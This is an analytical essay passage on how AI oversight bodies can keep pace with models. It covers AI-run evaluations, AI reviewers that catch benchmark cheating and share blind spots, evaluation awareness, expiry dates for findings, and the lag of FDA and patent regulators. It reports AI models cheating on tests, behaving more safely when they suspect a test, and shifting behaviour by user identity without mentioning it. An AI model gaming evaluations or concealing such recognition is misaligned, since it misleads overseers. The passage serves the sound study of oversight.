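### AI that builds, runs and reviews tests

An oversight body that uses AI for its own work can upgrade its tools as models improve. This is the best reason to expect a lasting gain in how fast overseers learn.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from Anthropic that automates most of a behavioural evaluation. A researcher describes a behaviour, such as sabotage during a long task. A model works out what would count as an example, invents scenarios, simulates the user and any software tools in each one, and scores the result from 1 to 10. Gupta and colleagues report that they conceived and refined four evaluations and generated the tests for 16 models in a few days.

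The researchers tested the tool on models with hidden instructions to behave oddly. It distinguished nine of the ten altered models from ordinary ones. The tenth had instructions to promote itself, which the ordinary model did just as often. On 40 transcripts that people had also scored, the best AI judge's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.86.

However, the results depended on which model ran the test. For one odd trait, the altered and ordinary models differed by about six points with most testers but by only one point with GPT-5. If an oversight body upgrades the model that runs its tests, scores may change even though the tested model has not. The body would need to run the old and new testers side by side for a while, which would use up some of the time saved.

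So far, AI has more clearly sped up the building of behavioural tests than of capability tests. *Bloom* was successful, whereas METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful. With *Bloom*, though, a person had already decided what to look for. A scenario that tempts a model to misbehave also doesn't have to be difficult, while a test of the newest models' abilities needs very hard tasks and a reliable way to mark them.

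Evaluators already depend on AI to review results. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), from the American centre CAISI, explains that CAISI had evaluated too many models on too many benchmarks for people to read every transcript. It had three AI reviewers read each one, using a list of known ways to cheat and information about the intended solution. Each reviewer rated its confidence that the model had cheated, and CAISI counted cases where the average rating was at least 5 out of 10. Evaluators can't realistically save time by skipping this work, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

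AI reviewers may even keep a test useful after models have saturated it. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers gave AI judges only transcripts of easy tasks that models had solved correctly. The judges compared how pairs of models had reached their answers, and the researchers used these comparisons to predict how well newer models would do on harder tasks. The prediction error was 5.3 times smaller than that of a baseline that used only the saturated scores, but the baseline was weak because it gave every new model the average ability of the older ones.

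The method was less reliable in other periods. In science and mathematics, it failed to improve on the baseline in four of ten periods, and it underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025. Those models worked in a new way, which is when an overseer would most need the judges to be accurate. Hiding the models' reasoning also made the errors three to four times larger in coding, hacking and science. To avoid those larger errors, evaluators of closed models would often need the developer's permission to see the reasoning.

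An AI reviewer can look accurate while missing most faults. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines AI judges of agents that handle transactions, cites earlier research in which judges recognised fewer than 25 percent of bad results. If 5 percent of transcripts contain cheating, a reviewer that catches only a quarter of those cases and never accuses an honest model will still be right about 96 percent of the time.

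Adding reviewers helps less if they make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as their abilities increase. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are substantially more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 percent of cheating. If their errors are independent, 4 percent of the cheating will get past both reviewers, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.25, 8 percent will.

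Using models from different developers is a sensible precaution, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that it made errors less correlated without removing the models' shared blind spot. Reading the models' internal activity instead of their written answers reduced the share of false claims that two judges both accepted from 13.3 to 9.1 percent. The share fell because the judges became more accurate, but their remaining errors were at least as correlated as before.

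The same research also provides a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A claim and its opposite can't both be true, so two judges who accept both must have made the same mistake.

The objection is strongest when the reviewer has to notice something that the tested model also failed to understand. It is weaker when the reviewer has information that the tested model lacked, such as the intended solution in the American centre's system. It hardly applies when the reviewer only has to check whether a program produces the right output, although a model may still cheat to produce it. People can read a random sample of the transcripts that AI reviewers passed and estimate how much the reviewers miss. *Catching One in Five* argues that evaluators should use this miss rate to correct their results. If reviewers find 40 cases of cheating and the sample suggests that they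 catch half, the best estimate of the total is 80.

AI can therefore shorten the time it takes to build tests and examine each model, and it could continue to do so as models improve. But if people still have to do a fifth of the work, the whole process can become at most five times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. Developers also use AI to speed up their own research, sometimes with models that no overseer has yet been able to use. If AI doubles both g and k, the gap in capability stays the same.

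### A market of private auditors

Private firms can offer higher salaries than governments and don't have to follow civil service hiring rules. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets" to use this advantage. The government would decide what results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would write their own rules and tests and compete for customers. The government would check whether they achieve the required results and could withdraw the licences of those that don't.

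Such a market could shorten the delay in changing rules as well as in hiring, since a private regulator can replace an outdated test without waiting for legislation. But the government has to be able to measure the results. It could compare the accident rates of driverless cars under two regulators, but two regulators responsible for preventing biological attacks would probably both have a record of no attacks, whether through skill or luck. The government would then have to judge their methods, which requires much of the expertise that the market was supposed to provide. The regulators' customers would be AI companies, including Clark's own, and they would be tempted to choose the least demanding regulator.

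Brundage and colleagues also want many more private auditors, commercial and non-profit, partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for expertise and speed. Governments would encourage demand by requiring audits of the AI they buy. An accreditation programme would certify auditors by level and specialty, and small firms could work together to cover all the necessary skills. An "auditor of auditors" would supervise them and could withdraw their accreditation. Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit that supervises the auditors of American listed companies.

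Some of the people making this case could benefit from it. The paper's many co-authors include staff of UL Solutions, a testing and certification company, and of the AI Underwriting Company, which offers certification for AI agents. This is a reason for some caution about the paper's forecasts of what a larger industry could achieve, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Payment is a more serious difficulty. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that no payment depends on the result. A company could follow this rule and still give its next contract to a friendlier assessor. There are also few frontier developers, so each would be an important customer. An auditor whose income came equally from five of them would lose a fifth of it if one left.

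Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts prevent companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between companies and auditors. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. For instance, companies could pay into a common fund that a public body would use to hire auditors. An auditor would then have less to lose by criticising a company, though it would still need the company's cooperation to do the work well.

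Demand for auditors may grow before anyone agrees on what an auditor should be. In the White House accord of September 2026, large AI companies promised to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't specify who qualifies, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality, and one might hire a firm that helped design the safeguards it was checking. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter entry requirements, but the accord does leave these questions open.

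Desai adds that testing models and auditing company controls take different skills, and that neither automatically qualifies someone to assess a whole AI system. An accreditor would therefore need both kinds of expert, and would have to recruit them from the same small pool that auditors do.

Accreditation could also create a new lag. If an accreditor required auditors to use particular tests and took 18 months to revise the list, the time between revisions would be more than five times the service life of METR's enlarged suite. It would be safer to accredit auditors for their competence, independence and record of updating their methods, and let them choose the tests. But this would give the accreditor a harder judgement to make and could make incompetent auditors harder to detect.

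More auditors can examine more companies, but they don't necessarily learn faster. If ten auditing firms each need six months to understand a new kind of model, all ten are six months behind. A market therefore increases the number of companies audited more reliably than it increases k. Competition could also slow learning across the industry, because a firm that discovers a new way for models to cheat has a commercial reason to keep it secret.

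### Sharing tools and results

Public institutes and non-profits have less reason to keep their methods secret, and they already share much of their software. Britain's AISI released Inspect, an evaluation framework, in 2024. It says a companion collection now contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations, and over 240 people have contributed to Inspect itself. Apollo Research gave up its own framework after a three-month trial, saying that Inspect had features that would have taken months to build. METR built its evaluation platform, Hawk, on Inspect and has since released it. At least one government unit uses Hawk.

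In June 2026, AISI also published an *Engineering Playbook* on the less visible parts of an evaluation, such as running untrusted code safely and controlling the cost of calls to models. A new institute that uses this work can start testing sooner, and a recruit who knows Inspect can move between institutes with less retraining. But much of this gain comes only once, when an institute adopts the common software, while models keep improving.

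Institutes that build tests together can save work each time the tests need updating. If keeping one kind of test up to date takes about 3.7 teams, as in the earlier example, four institutes working separately would need nearly 15. If they shared one series of tests, each could contribute about one team. AISI reports that in a joint exercise in 2025, Singapore led the work, France and Kenya contributed new tasks and tools, and Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's annotations. Several countries also translated the tests into their own languages, which no single institute could easily have done.

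The savings from sharing last as long as the institutes keep contributing, but each test takes just as long to build, so designers must aim as far ahead of current models as before. Sharing lets the institutes start more tests at once, including some in case progress is faster than expected.

Institutes can also examine a model together, which avoids duplicated runs and lets staff check one another's interpretation. In July 2026, the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The same month, according to AISI, an international network of institutes met in Seoul to continue outlining best practice in evaluation.

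Institutes that use common tests all inherit the same faults. If several institutes had relied on SWE-bench Verified, whose scoring was faulty, their agreement would have added little confidence in the results. Wider sharing also makes it harder to keep tasks out of training data. Institutes could reduce both risks by using the same software but keeping some tasks private and marking them independently, though this would save them less work.

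Evaluators can share software more easily than findings. Under confidentiality terms like OpenAI's, an evaluator who discovers a new way for models to cheat may need the company's permission to tell another institute. A developer could agree in advance to let evaluators exchange such findings under the same confidentiality rules. Otherwise each institute may have to discover the problem itself, using up part of its short period of access.

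## Failing unnoticed and failing visibly

Sharing work and using AI can shorten the lag, but an oversight body will still sometimes fall behind the models it has to judge. The harm this causes depends partly on whether anyone notices.

A silent failure occurs when oversight stops working but its outputs look the same as before. A smoke alarm with a dead battery fails this way, because it is as quiet as a working alarm when there is no fire. Manufacturers therefore make alarms chirp when the battery runs low. Graceful degradation means that when demands exceed capacity, a system visibly gives up some functions but still provides protection. A hospital does this when it postpones routine operations during an epidemic, tells its patients, and keeps the emergency department open.

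### Fail-safe defaults and graceful extensibility

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder explained why some faults stay hidden. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, they recommended "fail-safe defaults", meaning that a computer should refuse access unless a rule permits it. If someone leaves a legitimate user off the list of permitted people, that user can't get in and complains. If the computer admits everyone not on a banned list, leaving an intruder off that list lets them in, and they have no reason to report the mistake.

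The same reasoning applies to AI releases. If a developer may sell a model unless an evaluator objects, nobody complains when the evaluator misses a danger. If the developer needs a favourable finding before selling, an evaluator's delay may hold back a harmless model. The developer will protest at once, so the delay is easy to notice, though it may cost the developer and its customers a lot. A wrongly favourable finding would stay hidden under either rule.

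David Woods, who studies the safety of complex systems at Ohio State University, uses "graceful extensibility" for a system's ability to stretch when events its designers didn't plan for push it to its limits, and calls systems without it brittle. One pattern in this work is decompensation, in which people make up for a growing problem so well that observers see nothing wrong, until the people compensating run out of capacity and performance collapses. An evaluation team can compensate by working weekends, repeating fewer runs and reading fewer transcripts. Its reports still come out on time, so punctuality is weak evidence that the team is coping.

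Suppose a team can properly examine ten models a year and developers release fifteen. If the team spends a third less effort on each model and tells nobody, it fails silently. If it closes, everyone can see the failure, but it no longer protects anyone. If it borrows staff and examines all fifteen, it is resilient in the ordinary sense of carrying on under strain. That is the best result while the borrowed staff stay, but the team still needs a plan for when they leave. To degrade gracefully, it would examine the ten models that could do the most harm and name the other five as unexamined. Whether the public is still protected from those five depends on the fallback rule for unexamined models.

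### Gaps that look like good news

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at UK AISI, draws on interviews with 25 experts and identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. For example, developers might switch from models that reason in readable text to models that reason in hidden internal states. In its summary of the work, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, UK AISI judges that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems, but warns that nobody routinely tracks many of the properties they depend on, so some loss of oversight "could go unnoticed". This is mostly a forecast, but similar failures have already occurred on a small scale.

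OpenAI's report on its o3 model, for instance, gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59 percent, on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question. SecureBio, which developed the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to find every correct choice, and o3 scored 44 percent to o1's 35. The easier version may have been saturated, and a reader who saw only its results would have thought o3 was no better at virology than o1. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended method, because SecureBio published it after the o3 report. METR made a similar problem visible by warning readers that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

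People can also mistake an unexamined model for a cleared one. Suppose an oversight body examines six of ten new models and publishes warnings about two. Eight models have no warning, but the body has cleared only four of them. A customer who treats the absence of a warning as approval will wrongly assume that the body examined the other four.

The scope of testing can shrink in a similar way. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026), it directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of what models can do in cyberspace. Those agencies decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and the head of the NSA decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Someone who hears that the government has tested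 a model might assume that the tests covered biology and chemistry, which are part of the American centre's mandate.

Outsiders can't easily check. The order also called for a framework for companies to voluntarily give the government early access to models. The White House finalised a testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has since declined to release information about it. Work on other dangers evidently continues. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark to help agencies judge the risk from models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But the benchmark's publication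 doesn't show which models the government has tested with it.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can falsely reassure evaluators even when the test is hard and they examine every model. *SayDo* (2026) reports tests of models that control simulated robots, in which some of the tasks would be hazardous to carry out. One open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24 percent of cases when its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39 percent of cases otherwise. Two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they seemed to suspect a test.

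If suspicion caused that difference and the model never suspected a test in real use, its true rate of unsafe behaviour would be 39 percent. A test that the model suspected a fifth of the time would give 36 percent, which is close to the true rate. If a later version behaved the same in real use but suspected the test four-fifths of the time, the result would fall to 27 percent, and an overseer comparing the two results would wrongly conclude that the model had become safer.

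Suspicion may not be the cause, though, because the most obviously dangerous scenarios could make a model both more suspicious and more careful. *SayDo* also found no sign that awareness systematically influenced outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct behaviour in a simulated test, guessed that the testers wanted it to pour the liquid anyway, and poured it.

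Other evidence is mixed too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers altered models' awareness of being tested. The size and direction of the resulting change in safety-related behaviour varied between models. In another experiment, adding or removing statements of awareness in the reasoning of open-weight models had at most small effects on their answers. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) argues that researchers should distinguish between recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, concludes that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness the researchers measured. For example, a report that a model showed no evaluation awareness may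 mean only that the model never mentioned a test.

When a model doesn't mention recognising something, that is becoming weaker evidence that it hasn't. In August 2026 the non-profit lab Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, a study of how models respond to the user's identity. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 identities, 70 of them well-known people in AI. The tasks included grading answers, predicting the model's own behaviour in ethical dilemmas and handling borderline requests.

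With the well-known AI figures, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said. The effects were larger for some individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training at Anthropic, its confidence fell by 5 points, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious.

The models' reasoning rarely revealed any of this. In the main experiment, models explicitly showed that they had recognised the user in only 0.84 percent of 14,066 trials, and mentioned an evaluation in 1.5 percent. Zhong and colleagues then compared 24 models using Askell's identity. Claude Opus 4.5 showed that it recognised her in 30 percent of its reasoning traces, while the latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3 percent, even though the shifts in behaviour remained. An evaluator who relied on such remarks to detect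 the problem would see fewer of them and might conclude that it was going away.

The study examines how a user's identity affects a model's behaviour rather than examining tests directly, and the average effects are small. But many alignment tests use invented people and companies, so they could miss behaviour that depends on a real user's identity. Invented people with the same employers as the well-known figures also shifted the model's behaviour in the same direction, though by less. Some of those employers were safety organisations, so an evaluator's email address alone might affect a test result.

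Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample what a model does when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples don't help people anticipate problems. Both have a point. Samples of ordinary use could show that a model refuses fewer harmful requests than it did in tests, but they would probably contain no attempt at a rare and catastrophic act.

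Evaluators can also measure how easily models recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes free software that does this for any evaluation that works with Inspect, the British institute's evaluation framework. An oversight body could publish the result beside the model's score, so that readers would know to give less weight to good behaviour in a test that most models recognise.

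### The American centre stops publishing

The public can lose sight of an oversight body's work while that work continues. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report of 9 June 2026, which cites unnamed sources. According to the report, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the American centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the new executive order. The pause mainly deprived customers, researchers and legislators of information. The government may have lost little, because the centre was still expected to evaluate models and work with other agencies.

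The pause was partial at first. NIST lists a completed assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released a week after the *Journal*'s report. But the centre's published assessments of new models that summer covered only Chinese ones, so readers had no comparable information about the weaknesses of American models. In November, ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House in June to let the centre publish where possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers. In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained of an "unstable environment" at the centre. He pointed out that the administration had instructed the centre, in its own AI Action Plan, to publish evaluations of Chinese models as appropriate.

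The centre's independence is also in question. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The following month, two former officials told the Associated Press, in the story ABC News carried, that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Kratsios has told lawmakers that it would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

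The centre was already part of the Commerce Department, whose head serves the president, so it never had a court's independence. None of these reports describes an altered finding, but if someone softened one, outsiders would have no original to compare it with. A public body can reduce that doubt by stating who reviewed a report before publication, what power they had to change it and whether they used it, as METR did after OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

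### Expiry dates, triggers and coverage figures

Oversight bodies could make these failures visible by giving each finding an expiry date. Even if a developer never changes a model, users find better ways to prompt it and connect it to better tools, so an upper limit on its ability that was sound when set gradually becomes too low.

Suppose tests put a model m doublings below a dangerous level of ability, the measurement could be wrong by u doublings, and better tools add r doublings a month. The finding should last no longer than:

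T = (m − u)/r

If a model is measured at two doublings below the danger level, with an uncertainty of one doubling, and tools add a doubling every six months, the finding holds for six months. If the uncertainty is as large as the margin, the test did not establish that the model was below the danger level, and adding an expiry date does not help. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed by more than 4.5 doublings, so they could not have supported a margin of two doublings.

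Wording also affects how quickly a finding goes out of date. In April 2026 CAISI, as the American centre was then called, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it was about eight months behind the frontier. That comparison became less accurate as developers released better models. A statement that the model was about as capable as the best models of August 2025 would still be true.

Expiry dates add to an oversight body's work. If it has 20 current findings that each last six months, it has to complete 40 renewals a year, but a team that needs two weeks for each full evaluation can complete only 26. The body could use shortened tests for some renewals and let findings lapse for models that few people still use. An expired finding means that the body no longer vouches for the old result, not that the model is dangerous.

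Some changes should end a finding before its expiry date, such as new weights, new tools, weaker safeguards or permission to use more computing power per task. An oversight body should measure changes against the last full examination, because a developer could otherwise avoid retesting by making many small updates. If a retest is required after half a doubling of ability, five updates of 0.2 doublings each would never require one individually, although together they double what the model can do. The developer must also have a duty to report changes, or the body must run regular spot checks of its own.

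To show its coverage, a body should publish how many relevant models were released, how many it examined and how thoroughly, and which ones it skipped. Its delay figures should include unfinished examinations, because otherwise it could improve its record by ignoring the hardest models. For example, if a body has finished three examinations in 10, 20 and 30 days while two other models have waited 90 days, the median delay is 20 days for the finished examinations but 30 days for all five.

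### Saying what a test can show

Even a current finding can mislead if evaluators claim more than the test supports. For example, if a model fails all of n independent attempts, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident only that its success rate is below about 3/n. After 60 failures, the success rate could still be about 5 percent, and at that rate an attacker would have better than even odds of succeeding within 14 attempts.

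An evaluator's access to a model also limits what they can claim about it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that tests of a model's outputs give only a preliminary assessment and that evaluators looking for deception need access to the model's internals. Evaluators without that access should avoid writing that a model "is not deceptive" when they only know that it did not visibly deceive anyone in the test.

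McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to develop *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting such details. It covers benchmarks of chemical and biological ability, though much of it would suit other subjects. A report should identify the exact version of the model and the safeguards active during the test, describe how evaluators drew out the model's abilities, and give the uncertainty in the scores. It should also state which results, set in advance, would rule a danger in or out, what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong, and how long people had to interpret the results before release. The standard assesses only reporting, so a poor test could do well if it were fully described.

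Reed and colleagues checked three of the most detailed reports of spring 2025 against this standard: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one report and seven were met by none. No report gave an example question, a full account of how the company drew out the model's abilities, or the conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong. The Opus 4 report described a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether the questions required planning or only recalling facts.

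Some omissions made results look less worrying. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. These reports predate the standard, and companies may have improved since. Developers wrote them, but an oversight body that left out the same details would mislead readers in the same way.

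The standard asks for predictions about near-term performance but not for an expiry date or a list of skipped models. A short finding that included both might read as follows, with an invented institute, model and figures:

> The Institute tested Model X, version 3.1, from 8 to 26 February 2027 with the developer's safeguards switched off. In 60 attempts, the model never took control of any of six simulated company networks. Skilled human testers took control of all six. If the attempts were independent, the model's success rate on these networks is below 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The Institute did not test other kinds of network, several copies of the model working together, or biological and chemical risks. In four attempts, the model mentioned that it might be in a test. The Institute doesn't know how often it recognised the test without saying so, or whether it would try harder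 in a real attack. This finding expires on 31 August 2027, or sooner if the developer changes the weights, adds tools or allows more computing power per task than the Institute used, or if anyone shows that version 3.1 can take control of one of these networks. Developers released 14 frontier models in the six months to February. The Institute examined six and has reached no conclusion about the other eight, which it lists on its website. The developer checked this text for trade secrets and requested no changes.

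### Objections to this much candour

Publishing the limits of testing could help attackers. A list of unexamined models could show them where to look for weak safeguards, and a detailed account of a biological test could teach someone what matters in building a weapon. The officials who paused the American centre's reports reportedly acted amid concern about cyberattacks and biological weapons. That concern is a good reason to withhold a working method of attack, but a much weaker reason to hide which version the centre tested, when, and for which kinds of danger. Attackers can try any public model themselves, so they would probably learn little from a list of unexamined models that they could not find out on their own.

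McCaslin and colleagues propose that when details are too dangerous to publish, a developer show them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, which then adds a statement to the public report. A government institute could do the same with its own findings by showing them to a partner abroad or a legislative committee with security clearance. Readers would have to trust the reviewer's statement, but they would at least know that somebody outside the institute had seen the evidence.

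Publication can also weaken future tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work suggesting that models trained on information about evaluations may behave more safely without mentioning a test. An oversight body should therefore keep most of its tasks private. It can still publish the number of tasks, the scoring method and one example task, since losing that task as a test would do little damage.

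Another fear is that a body that admits its gaps will lose its budget. Legislators may decide that an institute that missed eight of 14 models has failed. But members of Congress complained when the American centre's reports stopped, which suggests that publication can win political support. One agency's experience is weak evidence, and a private auditor may have more to fear from a client than a public institute has from a legislature. When reporting a shortfall, either could state how much staff time would cover it. If a proper examination takes 12 person-weeks, examining the eight missed models would take 96, or about two people's work for a year.

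The most troubling objection is that readers will ignore the limits. In its report on Opus 5.5, Anthropic cited outside testing as consistent with its own judgement, although METR had called its evaluation preliminary. Longer caveats would not have helped much. Evaluators could instead require by contract that a company citing a finding include its expiry date and main limitation in the same passage.

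Buyers could also enforce the expiry date by requiring a current finding before they sign a contract. A purchasing officer can check whether a finding has expired without understanding the statistics behind it. NIST says the American centre has an agreement to support evaluation when federal agencies buy AI, made with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. A purchasing requirement would not affect a model that a company uses only internally.

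## What happened when older regulators fell behind

AI oversight is too new to have much of a record, so the best evidence on what happens when examiners run short of time or knowledge comes from older regulators. Researchers have studied American drug reviewers, patent examiners and aircraft inspectors in particular detail. These cases are not a fair sample, because people tend to investigate a regulator after a disaster or when they suspect a problem, and few write reports on an office that fell behind without serious consequences.

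### Drug approvals close to a deadline

For two decades before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no deadline for reviewing new drugs, and critics complained that it was too slow. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees and spend the money on staff. In return, the FDA accepted deadlines of six months for drugs that promised a significant improvement and twelve months (later ten) for the rest. It had to meet the deadline for nine drugs in ten or risk losing tens of millions of dollars. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001. The average could exceed the deadlines because sending an application back for more work also counted as meeting them.

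In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of these deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found that 14 percent of drugs the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, a prominent safety warning on the label. The rate for drugs approved at other times was 3 percent.

The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug centre, added that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black box warnings but replied, in a 151-page memo, that the FDA had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the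 corrected rates as 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5 percent of the 226 others.

The corrected result depends on about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If five of the 13 belonged in the second group, the rates would be about 10 and 7 percent, leaving little difference to explain. The 88 drugs are also only 28 percent of the total, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority" unless the two sides counted different things.

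Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, re-examined the question using data on more drugs. They first showed that the deadlines affected the timing of FDA decisions. Under the six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about twelve times as likely as in the eighth. There was no such peak before 1992.

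They then looked at 337 drugs after approval. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The standard errors imply wide 95 percent intervals, roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

Drugs approved near a deadline may already have been different from other drugs, so Carpenter and colleagues matched drugs on several known characteristics. They also compared the deadline drugs with drugs approved at the same stage of review before 1992. Both checks supported their conclusion, though they acknowledged that no such study can rule out every hidden difference. They suspected that the damage happened in the last weeks of review, when the agency settles a drug's label and consults outside experts. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were less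 likely to go before an expert committee, and in a 2003 survey FDA staff had complained of rushing to finish labels.

The two sides never reached agreement. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reported that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant after they corrected errors in the data and added plausible missing variables. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had written the agency's reply to the first study, so he had a side in the argument, as did Carpenter. There is strong evidence that deadlines bunched decisions together, but the evidence that the bunching harmed patients is only suggestive and open to reasonable doubt.

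If Carpenter and colleagues are right, the FDA lacked time at the end of its reviews. Nobody could see this in a single approval, but the pattern emerged from years of safety records. They point out that anyone can see a missed deadline and that the punishment for it is quick and certain, whereas a poor decision harms the agency only later, if at all.

The FDA began to follow the deadlines less strictly in the spring of 2008, around the time of the first study, although Carpenter and colleagues don't say that the study was the reason. That study recommended relying more on staffing and less on deadlines, as Psychiatric Times reported. Abandoning deadlines altogether would have had a drawback, because Chorniy, Bailey and colleagues found in *Regulatory Review Time and Pharmaceutical R&D* that companies were less likely to develop drugs for diseases where FDA reviews took longer.

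### Patent examiners with fewer hours

The evidence from patents is stronger because the US Patent and Trademark Office accidentally created something close to an experiment by giving examiners fewer hours per application each time they are promoted. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these promotions to estimate how the same examiner's decisions change with less time.

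Patent examiners spend 19 hours on an average application, including reading it, searching earlier patents and publications, and corresponding with the applicant. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who can't find and explain a reason to refuse must grant the patent. Frakes and Wasserman therefore expected a shortage of time to lead to extra grants rather than random mistakes in both directions.

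The researchers collected 1.4 million patent applications and used freedom of information requests to get the job grades of about 9,000 examiners. The office mostly assigns applications at random within a technical field, so senior examiners don't receive better inventions. The researchers also compared each examiner with their own earlier record, which removes the effect of some examiners being more generous than others. The table shows the hours allowed in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and the rise in the grant rate across all fields.

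| Grade | Hours per AI application | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 (percentage points) | Same, allowing for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, with partial authority to sign | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

The average grant rate was 68 percent, so even the smaller estimate of 10.3 points is a large effect. Promoted examiners also searched less and issued fewer refusals for obviousness, the kind that takes the most work to justify.

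Promotion can also bring lighter supervision, which might explain part of the increase at the last two steps in the table, where examiners can approve some or all of their own work. It can't explain the increase at the earlier steps, where a senior colleague still checked every decision. Experience is another possible cause. Written Description (2014), a law blog, describes earlier research by Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat in which more experienced examiners granted more patents. Lemley and Sampat had no data on promotions, so they could not separate the effect of experience from that of hours. Frakes and Wasserman separated the two and found that grant rates rose in an examiner's first few years and then fell back, while each promotion still raised them.

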